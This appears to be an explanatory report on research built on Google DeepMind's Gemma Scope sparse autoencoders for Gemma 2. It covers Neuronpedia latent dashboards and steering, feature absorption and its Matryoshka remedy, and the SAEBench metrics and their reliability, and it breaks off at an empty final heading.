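# Research built on Gemma Scope: Neuronpedia, feature absorption, SAEBench and circuit tracing on Gemma 2

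## The released weights and how to look up a feature on Neuronpedia

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 2 family of open language models, on 31 July 2024. It did so that outside researchers could study how these models work internally without paying to train SAEs themselves. The SAEs are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Anyone can search the collection in a browser on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created.

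A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, which holds a vector of numbers for each token, and add their results to it. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma 2 model, a residual stream activation has 2,304 numbers.

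Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), explains that the neurons behind those numbers are each active for many unrelated concepts. Researchers had once hoped that each number would stand for one. An SAE exploits the fact that only a few concepts matter at any one moment. Relativity, for example, is relevant to a text about Einstein but almost never to one about omelettes.

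### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the release, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, $f(x)$, with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs have 16,384 latents, about seven for every number in a 2B activation. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's entry in $f(x)$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$.

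The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold $\theta$ for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 2 and the encoder computes 1.4 for it on one token, its strength is 0 and it adds nothing to the reconstruction. If the encoder computes 3.1 on the next token, the strength is 3.1, since JumpReLU does not subtract the threshold, and the decoder adds 3.1 times the latent's direction. An ordinary ReLU zeroes only negative values, so it would have kept the 1.4 as well.

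Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. Averaged over many tokens, that number is the SAE's L0. During training, Lieberum and colleagues scaled the activations to an average squared length of 1, which makes $\lambda$ easy to interpret. With $\lambda$ at 0.0006, one of the values they used, an extra latent lowers the loss on a token only if it removes more than 0.0006 of squared error. Earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, which reduces the number of active latents but also weakens the ones that should be active. A count jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient, so the team trained the thresholds with an approximate one.

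Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Its latents therefore arrive as numbered directions without names, and a latent may or may not match a feature, meaning a concept that the model itself represents. (Neuronpedia and many papers use "feature" for both.)

### What Google DeepMind released

| Gemma 2 model | Where the SAEs sit | Widths (latents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 26 layers | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | 16K and 65K |
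| 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 16K to 524K, doubling each time |
| 2B | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 1M |
| 9B, 42 layers | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | 16K and 131K |
| 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 16K to 524K, doubling each time |
| 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 1M |
| 27B, 46 layers | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131K |
| 9B, chat version | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16K and 131K |

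The two full sweeps alone produce 408 SAEs, covering three sites at two widths on all 68 layers of the smaller models. Most of them come in several versions with different values of $\lambda$, which brings the total above 2,000. The 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and all the others on 8 billion.

Few groups outside a large company could have paid to train Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing power as GPT-3's training did, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. One site at one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes. Earlier work had mostly covered small models or one layer of a larger one, and some of the best-known SAEs were trained on proprietary models that outsiders could not run. Having SAEs at every layer matters most for following a computation from one layer to the next.

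The release also includes one suite of transcoders, for the 2B model only. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a sparse set of latents, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. At equal L0, replacing an MLP with its transcoder damaged the model's predictions more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction did. An earlier study on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, had found the reverse, and Lieberum and colleagues could not say whether the larger model, the training method or a bug caused the difference.

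The Gemma Scope team's report ends with a list of open problems, and much of the outside research using the weights seems to address them. The problems include whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model, how much they miss, whether they beat fair baselines on real tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition. The team acknowledged that it could promise little, and wrote that the field had no agreed measure of a good SAE.

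### Finding a latent and reading its page

On Neuronpedia, a user picks a model, a layer, a site and a width. The source name combines the last three, so "20-gemmascope-res-16k" is the residual stream SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20. Neuronpedia's beginners' demo uses this SAE for Gemma 2 2B. According to the download page for the weights, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the demo's version has an average L0 of 71, meaning that on average 71 of its 16,384 latents (0.43%) are active on each token.

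Neuronpedia offers three ways to search for latents. A user can type a concept and get the latents whose labels are closest to it, or type a sentence and get the latents that fire most strongly on it. In April 2025 the site added a token-by-token version. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on a passage about the Magna Carta, where the top latent fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. A slider hides latents that fire on too much text to be informative, but a strict setting also hides latents for broad concepts, which should fire often.

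Each latent has its own page, which Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide calls a dashboard. The page shows the text excerpts on which the latent fired most strongly, the share of tokens on which it fires (its density), one or more automatic labels, and two lists of the next tokens that the latent's decoder direction makes more likely and less likely.

One latent in the demo SAE has the label "'score' or 'scores'". Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.080%, which means it fires on one token in 1,250, less often than the average latent. The tokens it promotes include "scores", "card" and "heet", which makes sense if the latent fires on "score" and the text continues to "scorecard" or "scoresheet". It also promotes "CURIAM", from the legal phrase "per curiam", for no obvious reason. The tokens it suppresses are mostly fragments of code and are little help in interpreting it.

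Other pages are harder to interpret. For latent 2878 in the same SAE, Neuronpedia lists three labels from three language models: "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". The latent fires on 2.1% of tokens, about five times the average, and promotes "and", "to" and "for", which none of the labels suggests. The list of promoted tokens is sometimes better evidence than the label. Another latent's labels all mention locations, one of them "locations followed by dashes or commas", and its promoted tokens are nearly all dashes. It seems to represent the dateline at the start of a news story, such as "PARIS —", though none of its labels includes the word "dateline".

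### Where labels come from, and what they leave out

A language model writes the labels. In Neuronpedia's older method, it receives the excerpts where the latent activates most strongly, with the activation on each token, and names the pattern. This goes wrong when a latent relates to the next token. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a latent from the layer 20 transcoder that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers", although the token after the strongest activation was "8" in every excerpt. A newer method, from June 2025, also supplies the tokens the latent promotes and the tokens that follow each peak, and produced the label "say 8". Lin warns that the new method may do worse on patterns that span longer passages.

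Some labels have a score. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a test in which a language model sees the label and a set of excerpts with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether the latent should fire on those tokens. In half of the excerpts the latent does fire on them, at strengths ranging from weak to strong. In the other half the latent does not fire, and the highlighted tokens are random. If the label is good, the model can tell the two kinds of excerpt apart. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that such a score does not separate how well the label is written from how interpretable the latent is.

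A dashboard is good evidence of what a latent fires on, but neither its excerpts nor its scores show what the latent misses. Every excerpt is there because the latent fired on it. If one latent fires on every "score" in English and another on only half of them, their strongest excerpts could look identical. Random text doesn't expose the difference either, because it seldom contains the word. Such misses turned out to be common in these SAEs, through a failure called feature absorption.

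The easiest remedy is the test box on the latent's page, where a user can type new sentences that contain the concept in as many settings as possible, plus a few near misses, and see where the latent fires. Neuronpedia's API can run the same test in bulk. Lin tested a latent that seemed to respond to words starting with "z" on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on all of them. The latent came from a Matryoshka SAE, a newer kind of SAE trained so that the first part of its dictionary also works on its own.

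Even a label that passes may describe nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models before any training. For each SAE they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels with the highlighting test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Only a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks still scored higher than the random ones.

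A random network still passes along which word it received, so an SAE trained on it can find latents that fire on one particular word, and those are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each latent responds to. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they stay tied to one or a handful. They did not test Gemma 2, and most of their SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, though a smaller set of runs with a billion gave similar results. Gemma Scope's latents may still be meaningful, but a high label score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model computes.

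### Intervening on the model

Changing the latent and observing the output gives stronger evidence. Ablation sets a latent to zero. If the latent has strength $f_i$ on a token and decoder direction $d_i$, the researcher subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation and runs the rest of the model. If the output does not change, either the model was not using that direction there or it could compute the same answer another way.

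Steering pushes the other way. It adds a multiple of the decoder direction while the model runs:

$$x' = x + c\,d_i$$

On Neuronpedia, a user selects a latent, sets $c$ with a slider and sends a message, and the site shows the normal and steered replies side by side. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide lists this addition as the default method; a negative $c$ pushes the concept down. The right size for $c$ depends on the latent. The tutorial *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI* sets $c$ to 240 for the demo SAE's latent 12082, which responds to dogs. That is nearly twice the latent's highest recorded strength of 125.39. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that raises the latent's strength inside the SAE and passes the decoder's reconstruction to the model. Unlike plain addition, this also introduces the SAE's reconstruction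 error.

In all of this, the researcher starts with a latent and tries to work out what it means. With a linear probe, the researcher starts with a concept, collects labelled examples, such as sentences that are and are not about dogs, and trains a simple classifier on the activations to find one direction that separates the two groups. A probe needs labels but no SAE, and it takes very little compute, so it is the natural alternative to any SAE meant for practical use.

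Google DeepMind announced a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters with both SAEs and transcoders, and uses Matryoshka training to fix some of the flaws researchers had found in the original. Neuronpedia now lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors, including latents from SAEs for Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. It also offers newer tools that translate activations directly into English.

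## Checking whether a feature fires whenever it should: feature absorption

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. The SAE reads the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and has 16K latents and an L0 of 59. As a classifier of S-words, the latent has an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are on S-words) with recall (the share of S-words on which it fires). However, the latent does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe for S-words classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of that one word.

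During the LASR Labs research programme, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described this failure in *A is for Absorption* and named it feature absorption. A general latent does not fire on some inputs where it should because a more specific latent represents its direction instead.

### What the ablations on "short" prove

The team showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They measured the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Then they ablated the latents on the token "short" one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other latent came close to 0.5. The model's answer therefore depended on something that latent 1085 adds to the residual stream.

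Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", so ablating it might have had an effect because the model no longer knew which word to spell. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from the latent and ablated only what was left. This had no significant effect, which means that the model was using the S component.

That component is easy to overlook because the cosine similarity between latent 1085's direction and the probe's is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" with about five times latent 6510's strength, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Someone reading latent 1085's dashboard would correctly label it "short" and have no reason to think it was related to spelling.

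Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept by a rule that a person can recognise. In a layer 0 SAE, for example, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Using both instead of one raises a probe's F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01, so a researcher who finds both has the whole concept. Absorption follows no such rule, and a person would have no reason to expect "short" to be an exception among S-words.

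### Why training produces it

Absorption makes the SAE sparser without making its reconstructions less accurate. Take a parent feature $f_1$ ("starts with S") and a child feature $f_2$ ("short") that never occurs without it. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent's encoder reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$, so the latent activates more weakly when the child feature is present, and its decoder writes $f_1$. The child latent's encoder reads $f_2$, and its decoder writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, which restores the part of $f_1$ that the parent latent leaves out.

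When both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is perfect at every value of $\delta$. The sparsity cost does change. Under an L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' strengths, the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues also trained a toy SAE on artificial data, with the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The latents' strengths at those rates are:

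| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $2-\delta$ |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparsity penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 with no absorption and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption. The trained SAE learned full absorption, so its parent latent fired only when the child was absent. When the features occurred independently, the same kind of SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

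The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal and always equally strong, that the penalty is L1, and that the weights belong to the family above. It shows that absorption gives a lower loss within that family, but not that training must produce absorption. In the toy experiment, training did produce it in a very small SAE.

Gemma Scope's penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they fire. A parent latent that fires at 0.1 counts as much as one that fires at 1, so the average count stays at 0.30 for every $\delta$ below 1 and drops to 0.25 only at $\delta = 1$. Only full absorption therefore lowers the penalty. Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active latents doesn't prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a toy SAE of that type, where silencing the parent latent lets another latent fire.

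Real features also vary in strength. When the team let the parent's strength vary in an L1 toy model, the parent latent often fired weakly, at 0.22 when it should have been 1, rather than not firing at all. A single child latent cannot represent every ratio of parent to child, and the parent's weak firing corrects the difference. This partial absorption is harder to measure.

### How to detect absorption

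Chanin and colleagues' test works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, and hold back 20% of the tokens for testing.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one, and add another as long as it raises the F1 of a k-sparse probe by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting from counting as absorption.
3. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
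4. On each of those tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every latent on the model's answer.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The team chose both thresholds in step 5 by inspecting cases. They report that any similarity threshold up to 0.05, or any lead threshold from 0.5 to 3.0, should work about as well.

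The test stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, which are numbered from 0. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's own token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, ablating anything on the word's token has almost no effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the letter, so the test can't be used on the layer 20 SAE in Neuronpedia's demo. The test also undercounts absorption because it misses cases where two latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly.

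Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a measurement that works at any layer. For each token they add up how much of the probe's direction the main latents contribute ($M$) and how much the other latents contribute ($A$). If the main latents fall short of the amount in the model's own activation, the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

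If the main latents contribute 3 units and the others 1, the score is 0.25. On "short", where the main latent contributes nothing, it would be 1. This version captures partial and shared absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the direction. The benchmark's settings also count any positive contribution from another latent, however small, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap. SAEBench's version is more useful for comparing SAEs, but the original test is better evidence that a particular case is real.

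### Wider and sparser SAEs absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Among Gemma Scope's 16K and 65K SAEs, the rate was higher in the wider ones and in those with a lower L0. It varied a lot between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. The effect of width makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more latents like the one for "short", each of which can absorb a more general feature.

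The trend continues in much larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues scored Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K to 1M latents on the 2B and 9B models, and absorption got worse with width in both. Scores for automatic labels improved over the same range, so anyone who chose a Gemma Scope SAE by its label scores would tend to pick one with more absorption.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but also lowers the latents' precision. In the first-letter task, latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but even in those ranges no SAE matched the linear probe.

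Spelling is an unusual thing to test, but absorption also occurs with at least one concept that has more meaning. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several widths on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

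The gaps also affect interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B gives by zeroing the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked best with 16K SAEs and an L0 of 75 to 150. The best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average, but some tokens changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing latent 6510 does nothing on a token where it is already inactive.

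### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its dictionary has nested levels, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full width. Training adds up the reconstruction error at every level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. A further term keeps latents from falling out of use. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first level and the latent for "short" is in a later one. The first level has to reconstruct "short" without the specialised latent, so turning off the general one would increase the error there. In a toy model with a known tree of features, parent latents in a standard SAE stopped firing when their children fired, while those in a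 Matryoshka SAE kept firing.

The advantage holds on Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on layer 12 with the same data, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. The researchers report that hierarchical SAEs led by 30 to 40% on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. As the number of latents grew from 4K to 65K, absorption worsened clearly in every other type but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the best standard types, and above an L0 of 200 they often had no advantage on the benchmark's tests.

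The main objection is that the inner levels are very narrow SAEs, and narrow SAEs have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features into one latent. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for two features, a parent that occurs on 25% of inputs and a child that occurs on a fifth of those. Leaving out bias terms, the squared error averages 0.050 if the latent points exactly along the parent. It falls to 0.038 if the latent tilts towards the child, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's. Training the paper's toy SAE produced a tilt of about that size. The reconstruction term causes this mixing, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove it when one feature implies the other.

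To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and kept training both the enlarged SAE and an unchanged copy. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should change. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. The result was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at greater widths, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried.

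Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging, and a Matryoshka SAE likewise has less absorption but more hedging in its general latents. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each level counts in the loss, but neither problem went away. Accepting more hedging to reduce absorption still seems worthwhile for someone who needs a general latent to fire on every case, because a slightly impure direction is a smaller defect than a failure to fire.

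### Proposals from 2026

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent fires, which rules out the pattern seen on "short" for any pair that the tree gets right. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs were about level with Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better, but many more of their latents never fired. The same tests included a method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from what remains to be explained. It did worse on absorption than a standard SAE.

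A more theoretical paper asks when a shared direction becomes the cheaper code. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ related concepts that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Coding each one separately costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity. Using only a "fruit" direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each fruit. The shared direction is cheaper once

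$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits, that means a $\lambda$ of at least 1.5 times $\alpha^2$. The formula predicted the switch to within 6% in all 30 artificial settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. The measure the team registered in advance showed the opposite of the predicted trend. They developed the successful measure afterwards, then confirmed it on new word families. "Absorption" here means that the parent replaces the children, whereas on "short" the child replaced the parent. Zhang and colleagues say that their formula does not predict the kind of gap seen on "short".

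### Working with the existing weights

None of this repairs the Gemma Scope SAEs that people already use. However, a user can find the gaps for a particular concept with labelled examples and a probe, as in the first three steps of the test above. On each token that the latent misses, the user can then look for another active latent whose direction partly aligns with the probe's. In most of the cases that Chanin and colleagues detected, the cosine similarity was between 0.05 and 0.15. Zeroing the main latent alone leaves part of the concept in place, so any ablation should also include the absorbing latents, or at least their component along the probe. If the aim is only to detect the concept, the probe is a better tool than the latent.

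For a general concept, a width of 16K is safer than 65K or 1M, and an L0 of around 50 to 100 is a reasonable starting point. Rare concepts may need different settings; the latent for "z", for example, did best at the lowest L0.

Another option is to keep the model and change the SAE. In the release post *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, Chanin offers residual stream SAEs of width 32K for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which anyone can browse on Neuronpedia. Their most general latents come first, in positions 0 to 127. One of these at layer 12 responds very noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Chanin warns that hedging may spoil such latents. The SAEs were also trained on only 750 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope's.

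Google DeepMind says Matryoshka training helps the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 detect more useful concepts, but those SAEs work only with Gemma 3, so they cannot provide the missing results for Gemma 2.

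## Choosing an autoencoder and testing it on a task

Gemma Scope offers more than 2,000 SAEs, and absorption is only one of the ways an SAE can be bad. Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against the features that Gemma 2 really uses, because nobody has a list of them. They rely on proxies instead, usually how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. This proxy can be misleading, because an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own latent, which would explain nothing.

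Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to judge SAEs on a wider range of properties. It was a project of MATS, an AI safety research training programme, and the team presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight metrics, grouped under four capabilities:

| Capability | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
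| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can write a label that predicts where a latent fires |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept |
| Concept detection | Absorption | How much of a concept other latents have taken over |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier |
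| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one concept's latents leaves related concepts alone |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether swapping latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |

In k-sparse probing, SAEBench trains a linear probe on only $k$ latents to classify texts, for example by whether they are in French. It averages each latent's strength over each text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. The 35 tasks also cover professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics. The main results use $k = 1$, so each probe uses a single latent.

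SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The training set contains biographies of male professors and female nurses, and no others, so a classifier can tell the professions apart by gender. SAEBench ablates the latents most relevant to gender and then tests the classifier on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

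where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, ablation raises this to 75% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43.

For TPP, which needs no such bias, SAEBench trains one probe for each of several professions, such as dentist, architect and attorney, and ablates the latents most relevant to one of them. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.10. The number in a name such as "TPP top-50" is the number of latents ablated.

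### What the benchmark found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, and scored them alongside Gemma Scope's SAEs.

Better reconstruction did not predict better scores on the other tests. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, reconstructed best. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on reconstruction but led on five of the eight metrics, including k-sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. The team suspects that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

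Wider SAEs reconstructed better, but most types scored worse on SCR as width increased. The pattern held for most types when the team varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, which suggests it wasn't just an artefact of ablating 20 latents, a smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, both SCR and TPP scores declined with width.

No single L0 was best on every measure. A low L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP. Probing and SCR scores were sometimes highest at intermediate values, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The layer also matters, as unlearning scores were close to zero at layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, regardless of width.

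SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model, which should have raised doubts about the metric. The team attributed the higher scores to the random model's probes, which were less accurate to begin with, and advised against comparing TPP across models.

### How far the scores can be trusted

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), SAEBench co-author Chanin audited six of the benchmark's tests and found problems that also affect comparisons within one model. The six include sae-probes, a later version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

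The simplest check was to score one SAE five times with different random seeds. Chanin used the Gemma Scope SAE with 65K latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs is noise in the test:

| Test | Mean score | Noise (standard deviation / mean) | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
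| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each. A smaller gap could easily be noise. Chanin calculates it from the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs, at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

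Suppose one SAE scores 0.09 on TPP top-50 and another scores 0.15. The SAEs cannot be ranked, even though the second score is two-thirds higher, because the gap of 0.06 is below the smallest reliable gap of 0.083. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower that threshold to about 0.05, and a gap of 0.06 would then be enough to rank them.

More runs don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP fell in all four whenever the test ablated 50 or more latents, and SCR top-10 fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the SAEs worse.

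Researchers who develop SAEs usually need to compare versions that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four such versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are sae-probes at $k = 1$, sae-probes at $k = 5$ and RAVEL's combined score. On SCR top-10, a different version scored best with each seed.

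Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with its true quality, measured by how closely its latents matched the known features. The rank correlation with true quality was 0.49 to 0.87 for k-sparse probing with $k = 16$, depending on the task, and about zero for TPP top-10. For SCR it was 0.65 with 10 ablated latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the second setting. Even with 10 ablated latents, a perfect SAE built from the known features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

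Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Without these metrics, there is less evidence that wide SAEs separate concepts badly, but the absorption results, which the audit did not cover, still support that conclusion.

Most of the remaining tests can't detect a faulty decoder, because the two probing tests and automated interpretability use only the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Its k-sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, though nobody could have steered with it. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone choosing an SAE for steering should therefore check RAVEL as well as sae-probes. An SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on k-sparse probing, so a score in the 0.70s may mean very little.

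### Detecting concepts

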